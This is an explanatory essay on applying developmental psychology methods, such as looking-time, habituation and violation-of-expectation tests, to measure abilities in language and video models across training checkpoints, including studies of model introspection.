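# Measuring cognitive development in AI systems with methods from developmental psychology

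## How psychologists study subjects who cannot report their own abilities

Developmental psychology studies how perception, thought and behaviour change with age. Its youngest subjects cannot speak or follow instructions. To learn whether a five-month-old understands that a hidden toy still exists, a researcher has to infer the answer from the infant's behaviour, such as where it looks and for how long, what it reaches for, or how often it kicks. Since the late 1950s, psychologists have developed methods for doing this, along with rules about what a researcher may conclude from each. Some psychologists and computer scientists now want to use the same methods on AI systems, especially language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

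Researchers' conclusions about a subject's abilities depend heavily on which behaviour they record. *What's in a look?* (Aslin, 2007) reports that in the early 1960s, mainstream ophthalmology textbooks still described newborns as blind and audiology textbooks described them as deaf. Researchers who relied on reaching, which takes considerable motor control, thought that infants' cognition stayed rudimentary until the end of the first year. Those views changed once researchers began to measure looking, which infants do spontaneously from birth.

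### The basic methods

In preferential looking, researchers show an infant two pictures side by side and record which one it looks at more. Robert Fantz showed around 1960 that infants prefer looking at patterned things to plain ones, and Daphne Maurer describes how researchers turned this preference into an eye test for newborns. The baby faces a grey field with a grey patch on one side and a patch of black and white stripes on the other. When the stripes are wide, the baby quickly turns to them. The researcher then narrows the stripes until the preference disappears, which gives an estimate of the finest pattern the baby can see. The method can miss an ability, because an infant may see the difference between two pictures but have no preference for either.

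Habituation studies create a preference by showing an infant one picture repeatedly until the infant looks at it less, and then showing a new one. Fantz reported in 1964 that infants' attention to a repeated image fell relative to their attention to novel ones. Aslin gives the usual criterion for habituation, which is that average looking time over three successive trials falls to half the average over the first three. If looking time then recovers for a new picture, but not in a control group that keeps seeing the old one, the infants must have told the pictures apart and remembered something of the old one. However, infants do not always prefer the new picture. Mather (2013) recounts in *Novelty, attention, and challenges for developmental psychology* that they often prefer the familiar picture after a short exposure and the novel one only after a longer exposure. The plan for *ManyBabies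 5*, a large study of this shift, described the causes of infants' visual preferences as poorly understood.

Violation-of-expectation studies build on habituation by testing what an infant predicts. After habituation, the infant sees one event that fits what came before and one that doesn't. If the infant looks longer at the event that doesn't fit, researchers take this as a sign that the infant expected the other, though some dispute this interpretation. *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes* gives the example of an experiment in which Amanda Woodward habituated six-month-olds to a hand reaching for one of two objects, then swapped the objects' positions. The hand now reached either for the same object in its new place or for the other object in the old place. Infants looked longer when the hand reached for the other object, which suggested that they had connected the reach with the object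 more than with the location.

Such experiments need strict routines. In *Better Together*, a study of whether 14-month-olds expect people to cooperate, each infant sat on the lap of a caregiver, who wore darkened glasses to block the films so that the infant could not pick up on the caregiver's reactions. The last frame stayed on the screen until the infant had looked away for more than two seconds in a row or had looked at it for more than 30 seconds in total.

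Researchers measure looking time after an event, but they use an eye-tracker to record anticipatory looking before it. An infant who looks at the place where something is about to happen has predicted it. In a 2006 experiment, Terje Falck-Ytter, Gustaf Gredebäck and Claes von Hofsten showed infants a hand moving toys into a bucket. Twelve-month-olds looked at the bucket before the hand arrived, as adults do, but six-month-olds did not. The two measures can give different results for the same infants, so an infant who does not anticipate an event may still look longer afterwards.

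Reaching and choice are older measures. Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist who founded much of the field, noticed that infants under about nine months do not search for a toy that a cloth completely covers. He concluded that they do not yet understand that objects continue to exist when out of sight. Other researchers offer an infant two things and treat the one it reaches for as evidence of what it prefers.

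Carolyn Rovee-Collier found a way to study much younger infants through their movements. When her six-week-old son was crying, she tied the belt of her dress to his foot and to the mobile over his crib. He kicked more once his kicks moved the mobile. *Making the World Behave* (Sen and Gredebäck, 2021) reviews the fifty years of research that followed. In the standard version, a ribbon connects the infant's leg to an empty stand for three minutes, to the mobile for nine, and to the empty stand again for three. Infants of two and three months doubled or tripled their kicking within a few minutes of gaining control of the mobile. One reviewer of the original paper dismissed this as "something a cockroach could learn", and another objected that Piaget had ruled it out.

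### From a behaviour to an ability

All these methods rest on what Aslin calls a linking hypothesis, an assumption about how the recorded behaviour relates to the process in the infant's head. The same behaviour can have different causes, which Aslin illustrates with adults at an election-night speech. The candidate's husband and a member of the opposing party watch the candidate's face for the same length of time, the husband to share the joy and the opponent to look for reactions that might be useful in the next campaign. An infant may likewise look for a long time because it is surprised, finds the pattern attractive or is still learning, or it may just be staring blankly.

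Psychologists distinguish rich and lean interpretations of the same result. A rich interpretation credits the infant with a concept or with understanding, while a lean one attributes the result to a simpler association or a perceptual preference. Elizabeth Spelke's work is the best-known example of the rich approach. In *Precis of What Babies Know*, she argues that humans and other animals are more likely to share central abstract concepts than the particular way things look, sound or feel to them. Aslin recommends describing results in terms of the simplest mechanism that would produce them.

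Dunn and Bremner (2016), in *Investigating looking and social looking measures*, show how much the choice of measure can matter. They habituated six-month-olds to an object, then either openly showed them a different one or covertly switched the object. Looking time rose in both cases, but social looking was more frequent after the covert switch, so only social looking distinguished a violated expectation from novelty.

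Sometimes the evidence supports a richer explanation over a simpler one. When Piaget's two-month-old son waved his arms while attached to some hanging toys, Piaget attributed the movement to joy. By the same reasoning, Rovee-Collier's infants kicked because the moving mobile excited them. But an excited infant should move all its limbs, and the increase appeared only in the leg with the ribbon. When researchers moved the ribbon to the other leg, the infants began to kick more with that leg and less with the first. This pattern fits learning rather than excitement, but it does not show that the infants understood how the ribbon works.

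Psychologists also distinguish competence, which is what a subject can do, from performance, which is what it shows on a particular test. Piaget's hidden toy is the standard example. As the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, many later researchers think that infants understand well before nine months that hidden objects still exist. On their view, the infants fail to search because they forget the toy or cannot yet combine the movements needed to uncover it and pick it up. Memory and coordination are then task demands, which are things the test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure.

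In the mobile experiments, young infants without a reminder stop responding to the mobile between a day and a week after training. But if two- and three-month-olds watch the mobile move for a while before the test, without controlling it, they kick as they did at the end of training, even a couple of weeks later. Sen and Gredebäck report that researchers in this tradition interpret the forgetting as a failure to access the memory rather than a loss of it.

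Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, applied the distinction between competence and performance to AI. Some small models gave higher probabilities to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones but did badly when asked to judge which sentences were grammatical. Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, coined the term "auxiliary oversight" for overlooking that a model may fail for reasons like this. Researchers can make this mistake by giving a model less help with a task than the human participants received. A model can also perform better than its competence warrants if it finds the right answer in a way the test's designer did not foresee.

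### Three ways to study change

Researchers learn little about development from one test at one age. The quickest way to learn more is a cross-sectional study, which compares groups of different ages at about the same time. Each child takes part only once, so the study shows differences between groups but not how any child changes. In a longitudinal study, researchers test the same children again over months or years. This shows individual paths, but it is slow, families drop out, and children may improve simply because they have taken the test before. In a microgenetic study, researchers test the same children many times over the short period in which an ability is changing, so they can observe the change as it happens.

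Some study designs can hide an infant's shift from preferring familiar pictures to preferring novel ones. Some experiments varied the length of exposure between groups of infants. Later, Beverly Roder and colleagues observed the shift within individual four-and-a-half-month-olds. Mather notes that group data can obscure individual preferences because infants take in a picture at different speeds. Aslin raises another problem with comparing ages. Habituation depends on both telling pictures apart and remembering them, so an older group may do better because its memory has improved.

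### What could stand for age in a language model

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, the long first phase of training, the model receives stretches of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it assigned probability *p* to the actual next token, the penalty is −log *p*, which is small when *p* is near 1 and large when *p* is near 0. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text.

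In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023), Michael Frank, a developmental psychologist at Stanford University, collects estimates of how much more language these models receive than children do. GPT-3, the 2020 predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, trained on about 500 billion tokens, whereas a five-year-old in a talkative home has heard perhaps 60 million words.

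A second phase, post-training, uses examples, preferences or rewards to turn the pretrained model into an assistant or agent. Frank thinks this phase, in which people's feedback shapes the model's answers, probably made products like ChatGPT so good at responding appropriately in conversation.

During training, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model at particular points. Researchers can give each checkpoint the same test, as they might test a child at different ages. They have reason to expect changes worth measuring, because *The potential* (2025), a paper on language models as theories in cognitive science, reports that these models gradually become sensitive to syntax, word structure and meaning just from exposure to text.

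In some respects checkpoints are better subjects than children. Testing a checkpoint does not alter its parameters, so practice and boredom do not affect later results, and a researcher can go back to an earlier "age". A microgenetic study of a model requires only storage and computing time, if someone saved checkpoints often enough during training. But a hundred checkpoints from one training run are observations of a single learner, so the researcher needs further runs that start from different random values to find out whether its development is typical.

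Training progress is thus the closest equivalent to age in a model, but researchers also order models by size or release date. Models of different sizes are separate learners, since a small one never grows into a large one. If task demands lower small models' scores more, as Hu and Frank's result suggests, a steady rise in scores with size may partly reflect a greater ability to take tests. Successive releases of a commercial model are even harder to interpret, because the developer may change the size, the training text and the post-training together, and outsiders seldom learn exactly how. Even within one model's history, the step from the last pretraining checkpoint to the finished assistant changes the kind of training as well as the amount.

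### Why fluent speech is not enough

Methods designed for subjects who cannot speak can still be useful for studying chatbots, because a chatbot's answers to questions about itself are a product of training. Pretraining text is full of people explaining what they believe, remember and intend, and a model that predicts such text well can produce similar explanations whether or not they describe anything in the model. Post-training then changes which explanations the model tends to give.

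PsyPost's *Advanced AI can mimic human development stages, study finds* describes an experiment in which researchers had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer as children aged one to six. Over 1,296 trials, they measured the complexity of the language and the accuracy of the answers to questions about other people's mistaken beliefs. If a model can sound like a small child on request, then sounding like a thoughtful adult is also weak evidence that it thinks like one. Judging a model by how it talks is even less reliable because people project human qualities onto anything that talks to them in fluent English, as Mitchell put it in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026).

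What subjects say can still be useful data when researchers can check it against other behaviour. Mitchell's group gave models and people puzzles in which a hidden rule transforms one coloured grid into another, and asked the models to state the rule as well as produce the new grid. When the models got the grid right, they stated the intended rule about 70 per cent of the time, compared with about 90 per cent for people. Having the grids allowed the researchers to check the stated rules, and a model's rule nearly always described the grid it had produced, whether or not that grid was right. Mitchell takes this as evidence that the stated rule reflected how the model had arrived at its answer.

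Most methods for studying adults' knowledge of language require participants to reflect on language itself, so they do not extend to children, according to *Measuring Form and Function in Language Models* (2026). Researchers generally record children's spontaneous speech instead. Under Roger Brown's 1973 criterion, a child has acquired a form, such as the plural ending, when the child uses it correctly in at least 90 per cent of the places where an adult would have to use it.

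### The proposal to borrow the methods

The main argument for applying these methods to AI comes from a short comment, *Baby steps in evaluating the capacities of large language models* (Frank, 2023). Frank writes that language models do remarkable things but that the abstractions behind their behaviour are unclear, and that methods from developmental psychology can help to identify them. He compares the situation to a first contact with aliens and points out that his field has long experience with "another kind of alien intelligence: human children".

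Frank (2023) proposed rules for testing language models in a thread posted that April. At the time, people were sharing single screenshots of ChatGPT as proof that it could or could not reason. Frank compared this to giving one person on the street a computer-science problem and drawing a conclusion about all humans from the result. He called for at least dozens of test items and dozens of answers, with the task worded in several ways. He also wanted researchers to argue explicitly that the task measures the intended ability, and to include a control condition that differs from the test only in whether it requires that ability. After readers replied, he added that the items should not appear in the training data and that researchers should vary whatever model settings they can access.

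Mitchell, of the Santa Fe Institute, made this argument to AI researchers in an invited talk at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, on 4 December 2025. She criticised benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions on which developers compare their models' scores. She said that high scores rarely predict what a model can do in practice, so most benchmarks lack construct validity, meaning that they do not measure the ability they are named for. Her six principles are that researchers should beware of their own tendency to see human traits in machines; doubt every hypothesis, including their own, and run controls for the alternatives; vary the test items to see whether an ability is robust; be curious about the mechanism behind a score; separate competence from performance; and analyse errors and welcome negative results.

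Little of this is specific to studying infants, and Mitchell calls the advice on controls "Science 101". She told Quanta Magazine that she never had the chance to take a course in experimental methodology in her computer science department. Frank's rules and Mitchell's principles cover testing a model as it stands. Neither list includes following a model through training, which would be the counterpart to studying a child's development. *Running cognitive evaluations* (2023), a companion guide by Anna Ivanova, also covers what researchers can infer from a test result, and deliberately sets aside whether a machine can have mental capacities at all.

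Other researchers have begun to build similar tests. *BabyReasoningBench* (2026) adapts 19 tasks from classic studies of infants and children for "baby" language models, which are trained on material such as the speech between caregivers and young children. It compares the models' results with the ages at which children pass the tasks. *Measuring Form and Function in Language Models* objects to a common way of testing such models, in which the model picks the better of two sentences or answers. Young children cannot do most tests of this form, so for language at least there are no children's results to compare with the model's.

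## Choosing a response to record from an AI model

A language model has no eyes or hands, so a researcher must decide what to record instead of where a child looks or reaches. The researcher can compare the probabilities that the model gives to two prepared completions. The researcher can also list options in the prompt, the text that the model receives, and ask it to choose, or let it answer freely or act in an environment. Another option is to examine the model's activations, the numbers that the network computes internally as it processes text. These measures make different demands on the model, and they can lead to different conclusions about whether it has an ability.

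### Comparing the probabilities of two completions

With a language model, a researcher can stop a story just before the crucial word and compare the probabilities of two candidates. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, did this with stories in which one character puts an object somewhere and another character moves it. A story might end with "Dave looks for the book in the". The measure is the log-odds of the two locations:

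log₂ (p(start) / p(end))

If the model gives the start location a probability of 0.06 and the end location 0.03, the ratio is 2 and the base-2 log-odds are 1. A positive value means the start location is more probable. Swapping the two probabilities would give −1, and equal probabilities would give 0. A positive value counts as correct if Dave did not see the move, and zero or a negative value counts as correct if he did.

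The log-odds can show changes that a count of correct answers would miss. A model whose log-odds rise from −3 to −0.5 over several checkpoints is still wrong at every one, but the wrong answer has become much less likely relative to the right one. But the log-odds don't show how likely either word was overall. Probabilities of 0.0006 and 0.0003 also give log-odds of 1, so it is worth checking that at least one of the words had a non-negligible probability.

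When a word is made of several tokens, researchers have to choose how to combine the tokens' probabilities. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, added up the log probabilities, which is the same as multiplying the probabilities. This favors short answers, because each extra token multiplies the answer's probability by a number below one. Hu and Frank therefore used the average log probability per token when they compared answers such as "$10.00" and "$1.50".

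The nearest infant measure is preferential looking, which also compares two options and requires no instructions. Tan, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *DEVBENCH*, used this similarity to compare toddlers with models that process both pictures and text. The toddlers had seen two pictures while hearing a phrase such as "Look at the dog!", and researchers had recorded the share of time they looked at each picture. For the models, Tan and colleagues took a score *m* for how well each picture matched the words and converted the scores into shares:

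share of picture *i* = exp(β*m*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β*m*ⱼ)

The scaling factor β was set to the value that brought the model's shares closest to the children's, because a matching score has no natural equivalent in seconds of looking. The comparison therefore shows whether the same items are easy for models and children, but not whether their preferences are equally strong.

A model's probabilities are in one way easier to interpret than an infant's looking time. A high probability always means that the model predicts the word, but an infant may look longer either at what it expects or at what surprises it. Researchers can also use the probability of a single continuation to measure surprise, much as they use prediction error in video models.

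This method works best with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Most commercial models do not give outsiders the scores needed to calculate the probabilities, according to *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025). Trott and colleagues note that outsiders also can't check whether a closed model saw the test during training, and that the company may withdraw the model. The GPT-3 model used in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022), an earlier study with the same stories, was withdrawn.

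### Asking for a choice, an answer or an action

Any chatbot can answer a multiple-choice question, such as which of two numbered sentences is more grammatical. But the model must understand the question, compare the sentences and reply with the number of the one it prefers. It may also prefer whichever option comes first, so researchers usually present the options in both orders. The method resembles asking a child to point to one of several pictures, which works better with children who can follow instructions than with infants.

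A free answer is even more demanding, because the model has to produce the right words rather than recognise them. Children also understand words before they can say them, and Hu and Frank cite evidence that infants of six to nine months look at named objects well before they can name them. A model does not face the physical difficulty of speaking, but its knowledge may still fail to appear in what it writes. In the example above, sampling words from the model's probabilities would produce the start location only 6% of the time, even though the model assigns it twice the probability of the end location.

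The two kinds of test sometimes agree. *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* reports that GPT-3 scored 74.5 per cent on the paper's stories when the researchers compared probabilities and 73.4 per cent when the model wrote the answer. However, researchers seldom check whether the two kinds of test agree. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) notes that they usually test models either on judging language or on producing it, and then draw conclusions about linguistic competence in general.

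Both kinds of question can fail if the model does not understand the task. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) used a memory test in which the subject must track the item that appeared one, two or three steps earlier. The weakest model did badly because it did not understand the task, rather than because it had reached its memory limit.

Actions are the closest equivalent to an infant's reaching or kicking. A researcher can record which tool an AI agent uses, where it moves in a game or whether it accepts a job. This works with closed systems too, if they can act in the environment. The agent has to keep track of its situation, know which actions are available and give its commands in the correct format. It may fail at one of these even if it has the ability being tested, just as an infant may fail a task because of poor motor control.

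### Reading the activations

To study activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes an input, researchers often train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict some fact from them. The model does not have to answer any questions. The closest measure in infant research is a recording of brain activity, though a network's activations can be recorded in full. Outside researchers can use this method only on open-weight models.

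*XCOMPS* (2025), a test of conceptual knowledge in several languages, treats answers to prompts as performance, activations as competence, and probabilities as something in between. But a probe can find information that the model cannot use. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave checkpoints of OLMo 3 32B, an open model, nine numbered sentences and altered the activations for one of them. They asked the model which sentence was affected and trained a probe to answer the same question. After 8.4 billion tokens of pretraining, the probe was right 98.3 per cent of the time, while the model was at chance, 11.1 per cent. By the end of pretraining, the probe was right 99.1 per cent of the time and the model 89.6 per cent.

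A successful probe shows that the information is present in the network, but not that the model has the ability, so this result may not mean that the competence appeared long before the performance. The same kind of probe scored 37.2 per cent on the network before any training, when its parameters were random, compared with 11.3 per cent when the researchers shuffled the probe's labels. The probe had also learned from 288 labelled examples, whereas the model had none in its prompt.

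### Hu and Frank's experiments on task demands

The main evidence on how much the choice of response matters comes from Hu and Frank's 2024 experiments, which used models that are now old and mostly small. They tested 13 open models from five families (Pythia, OLMo, Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral), with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. None had gone through post-training. Hu and Frank compared a more demanding test with a less demanding one in each of four areas:

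| Area | Example of the task | More demanding test | Less demanding test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | Complete a grid of digits that follows a hidden pattern | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of fixed answers |
| Reflective reasoning | A chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more; find the price of the coat | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of the correct answer ($1.50) and the tempting one ($3) |
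| Word prediction | Predict the last word of a passage | Ask which word is likely to come next, then measure the probability of the right word | Measure the probability of the right word directly after the passage |
| Grammar | Choose between "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs" | Ask which sentence is more grammatical | Compare the probabilities of the sentences |

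The less demanding test generally gave better results. For word prediction, Hu and Frank defined the "demand gap" as the difference between the right word's log probabilities in the two tests. For the other areas, they converted each accuracy into the log-odds of a right answer against a wrong one and took the difference. For example, accuracies of 80 and 50 per cent correspond to log-odds of 2 and 0 in base 2, so the gap is 2. They plotted each model's gap but gave statistics only for how the gap changed.

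The gap tended to be smaller in larger models. This trend was statistically significant for analogical reasoning (p = 0.009), word prediction (p = 0.005) and, narrowly, grammar (p = 0.046), but not for reflective reasoning, where the larger models strongly favored the tempting answer and so did not score better. The gap hardly changed with size in the Pythia models, which were trained on about a tenth as much text as most of the others. On grammar, it also changed little with size in the OLMo models, and both families scored close to chance when asked directly.

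Hu and Frank then tested ten checkpoints of OLMo 7B on analogical reasoning and word prediction. The model did well on the less demanding tests earlier in training than on the more demanding ones. In word prediction, the direct probability of the right word soon levelled off at a high value, while its probability after the question kept rising. The gap between the more and less demanding tests changed significantly over training in both areas (p = 0.008 and p < 0.0001). However, Hu and Frank studied only one training run and used a single wording for each question.

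Choosing between fixed answers can be more demanding than writing one. Hu and Frank mention an experiment by Peter West and colleagues in which models did better at producing answers than at choosing them. They suggest this was because the wrong options were designed to be hard to reject.

Song and colleagues followed up the grammar comparison with 21 open models of up to 405 billion parameters and eight wordings of the question. Models below 70 billion parameters did better when the researchers compared probabilities, but those at or above that size did better when asked. This reversal is hard to explain if a question is simply the same test with extra demands. The two methods agreed only weakly about individual items, with a kappa of about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Song and colleagues suggest that models may use partly different knowledge to produce sentences and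 to answer questions about them.

### How a score can rise without the ability growing

These results make it harder to track an ability through training. If a model answers more questions correctly at each checkpoint, the ability may have grown, or the model may have become better at understanding questions and formatting its answers. A researcher who had tested OLMo 7B only by asking it to predict words would have concluded that its word prediction was still improving, even though the direct measure had levelled off.

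Recording both answers and log-odds at every checkpoint can help separate these explanations. If the answers improve while the log-odds stay flat, the model has probably become better at taking the test. If both rise, growth in the ability is more likely, though not certain, since even comparing probabilities requires the model to keep track of a story over several sentences. The risk of mistaking one for the other is greatest when a model moves from pretraining to post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions. A sudden improvement in answers at that point is weak evidence of a new ability unless the log-odds rise too.

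### What models report about themselves

A model's own estimate of what it can do would be a simpler response to record. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 programming tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they could do. Larger and newer models were generally no better at this, although the Claude models were improving. The newest models in the study date from late 2025, so later ones may be less overconfident.

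Barkan and colleagues also compared models' stated confidence with their choices. They offered each model nine programming jobs in a row, chosen so that it could do about half of them. The model gained a dollar for each success and lost a dollar for each failure. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting roughly half the time, though its stated confidence had fallen much less. Its choices looked more realistic than its estimates, but it had not become better at telling which jobs it could do. Barkan and colleagues attribute the change to caution about losses.

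A model can make estimates like these without access to its own workings, since an outsider can also guess that a long task will be hard. Researchers therefore ask whether a model has privileged access, or information about itself that an observer with the same evidence could not work out. *Looking Inward* (2024) reports that models could learn, with extra training, to predict their own behaviour in simple hypothetical situations, but struggled when the behaviour involved a long piece of writing. Song and colleagues tested models without such training and compared each with near-twins, such as versions trained from different random starting values. A model's answers about grammar predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted a near-twin's.

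*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a similar result for temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Models generally reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence, whatever the actual setting, and a different model could judge the temperature just as well from the text. By contrast, *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models have privileged access to how they would respond, though success on one task did not readily carry over to others.

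The most direct experiments change something inside the model and test whether it can report the change. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded the activations associated with a word such as "bread", added them to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials, and it raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. To count as a success, the model had to report the injection before mentioning the word, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own output.

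Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. Qwen3-235B detected up to 53.9 per cent of injections and correctly named up to 13.9 per cent, depending on where in the network they injected the concept. The corresponding figures for Llama 3.1 405B were 31.7 and 12.9 per cent. "Apple" made up 74.8 per cent of the wrong concepts Qwen named. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detected something unusual but could not identify it. Some of the detections may also reflect a tendency to answer yes. At one setting, Qwen agreed in 29 per cent of trials that it felt as though it had hands, though it reported injected thoughts more often than that.

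Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a model can notice something unusual without monitoring its own internal states. They added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but the activations were left unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had both reproduced Lindsey's basic result, often reported these trials as injections. Even when "the text was manipulated" was an answer option, they could not reliably tell an altered prompt from an injection. Lindsey found that Claude models could copy out a sentence correctly while also naming a concept injected over it, which suggests that they keep the text and the injected concept partly separate. Singh and colleagues could not run their own test on Claude because outsiders have no access to its activations. They conclude that detecting an injection doesn't prove that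 a model can introspect, but they don't claim that models can't.

A model's failure to report something is even weaker evidence. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers injected a "pain" state that changed a model's behaviour and that they could still detect in its activations when it answered. The model could learn to name the state without error. Yet in every test but one, it did not report the state more often than in matched controls, and in that test the excess was only 2.2 percentage points.

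A model's reports also depend on what it has learned to say about itself. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that removing the internal direction associated with refusals raised Gemma 3 27B's detection of injections from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) raised a Qwen model's sensitivity to injections from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, mainly by giving it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. Neither change taught the model to detect injections, so a similar rise between two versions of a commercial model might reflect only a change in how it talks about itself.

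The choice of response can change the stage of training at which an ability seems to appear. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* asked checkpoints of OLMo 3.1 32B whether they detected an injected thought. The pretrained model often said yes whether or not there was one, and reliable detection appeared only after a stage of post-training that used pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Rubin and colleagues asked the closely related OLMo 3 32B which of nine sentences they had altered, and it could answer by the end of pretraining. Detecting a change and locating it may be different abilities, but a study that used only one of these questions would place the start of "introspection" in a different phase of training from a study that used only the other.

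## Measuring surprise at impossible events

A violation-of-expectation test compares a subject's responses to an impossible event and a matched possible one, without relying on what the subject says about itself. Psychologists developed the method for infants in the 1980s, measuring how long the infants looked at each event. Computer scientists now apply it to video models and measure prediction error instead.

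### The drawbridge experiment

The method grew out of the dispute over Piaget's hidden-toy test. In the 1960s and 1970s, the psychologist T. G. R. Bower tried to test whether infants know that hidden objects still exist. Instead of making them search, he moved an object behind a screen and recorded whether they looked ahead to where it would reappear. *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm* (Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon, 2024) reports that other researchers found flaws in his experiments or could not repeat the results.

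Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, measured how long infants looked at possible and impossible events. They habituated infants of about five and a half months to a screen that swung back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge. They then put a box in its path. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box and stopped against it after 120 degrees. In the impossible event, the screen swung through the full 180 degrees as if the box were not there.

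The infants looked longer at the impossible event, the full swing. They were already familiar with that movement, so a simple preference for novelty should have made them look longer at the shorter swing. The researchers concluded that the infants knew the box was still behind the screen and expected the screen to stop when it reached the box.

Baillargeon (1987), in *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, found the same effect in four-and-a-half-month-olds and in three-and-a-half-month-olds who habituated quickly. The effect disappeared when the box was absent or out of the screen's path.

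### What longer looking means

Critics soon offered simpler explanations. Marshall Haith argued in 1998 that researchers should rule out every perceptual explanation before crediting infants with concepts. The obvious perceptual explanation for the drawbridge result is that infants often prefer a familiar display until they have finished taking it in, and the full swing was the familiar event.

In *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000) tested this idea with 36 infants. They habituated each infant to one of three events: a full swing with no block, a swing that stopped at a block, or a full swing that seemed to pass through a block. They then showed every infant all three events, plus a short swing with no block. They concluded that preferences for novelty and familiarity determined how long the infants looked. Later, Gregor Schöner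 and Esther Thelen reproduced the drawbridge results with a mathematical model of habituation that contained no concept of an object. Their model also accounted for some puzzling effects of the order in which infants saw the events.

Margoni and colleagues, one of whom ran the original drawbridge study, reply that the controls are evidence against the familiarity explanation. Infants did not look longer at the drawbridge's full swing when there was no box to block it. Among the three-and-a-half-month-olds, those who habituated quickly looked longer at the impossible event, while those who never habituated looked equally long at the possible and impossible events. If familiarity explained the effect, it should have been strongest in the infants who had not habituated to the swing.

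Some experiments leave out habituation. In one, four-and-a-half-month-old infants saw a hand release a box either on a platform or in mid-air, and the box stayed where it was. They looked longer when it stayed in mid-air. The difference disappeared when the hand kept hold of the box.

Another control gives infants a way to explain the impossible event. A toy rabbit passed behind a screen with a window in its upper half. A short rabbit would fit below the window, but a tall one should have been visible through it. Infants of five and a half months looked longer when the tall rabbit failed to appear in the window. Other infants first saw two identical rabbits standing on either side of the screen, which suggested that one rabbit had gone behind the screen and a different one had come out. These infants looked equally long at both events. Both groups saw the same test events, so the appearance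 of the events alone cannot explain why the groups looked differently.

Paulus (2022), in *Should infant psychology rely on the violation-of-expectation method?*, objects more generally that the method requires two inferences, from longer looking to surprise and from surprise to a particular piece of knowledge. Long looking can have other causes, as Aslin also argued, such as fear or disgust, and someone can be surprised without having the knowledge the researcher has in mind. Paulus adds that researchers have used looking studies to credit infants with abilities that children years older sometimes fail to show when searching or answering questions.

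A similar gap appears within infancy. *Investigating the social environment of the A‐not‐B search task* describes how eight-month-olds look longer when someone retrieves an object from the wrong one of two hiding places, but nine-month-olds often search in the first hiding place after watching someone hide the object in the second. Defenders of looking studies usually attribute the search errors to the demands of searching. Paulus answers that if every failure can be explained this way, nothing could count against the method, and he recommends giving it up. Stahl and Kibbe (2022) defend the method's construct validity.

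Changing the measure does not settle the matter. *Pupillometric VoE paradigm reveals that 18- but not 10-month-olds spontaneously represent occluded objects* used pupil size instead of looking time and found evidence of object permanence at a much later age than the drawbridge studies did. The best evidence for a rich interpretation is therefore a set of controls in which the effect disappears when it should, rather than a single difference in looking time.

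Even a convincing result shows only whether the infants were surprised, not how much. Margoni and colleagues warn that a looking-time difference twice as large in one experiment as in another does not mean that the infants were twice as surprised or held the expectation twice as firmly.

### From looking time to prediction error

Video models offer a more direct measure, because many learn by predicting missing parts of a video. The best-studied is Meta's V-JEPA. During training, a program hides large blocks of each video. A network called the encoder turns the visible part into a representation, a set of numbers that describes it. A second network, the predictor, estimates the representation of the hidden part. Training compares this estimate with the representation that a slowly updated copy of the encoder produces from the hidden part. V-JEPA doesn't have to reproduce the pixels, so it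 can ignore unpredictable visual detail.

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, turned this into a violation-of-expectation test:

1. Encode the first few frames of a short stretch of video.
2. Predict the representation of the frames that follow.
3. Encode the frames that actually follow, and measure how far the prediction is from the result.
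4. Move along by two frames, repeat, and average the errors over the whole video.
5. Do the same for the matched video, and subtract the possible video's error from the impossible one's.

In symbols, the error for a stretch starting at frame *t* is

*E*ₜ = ‖ predicted representation − actual representation ‖₁

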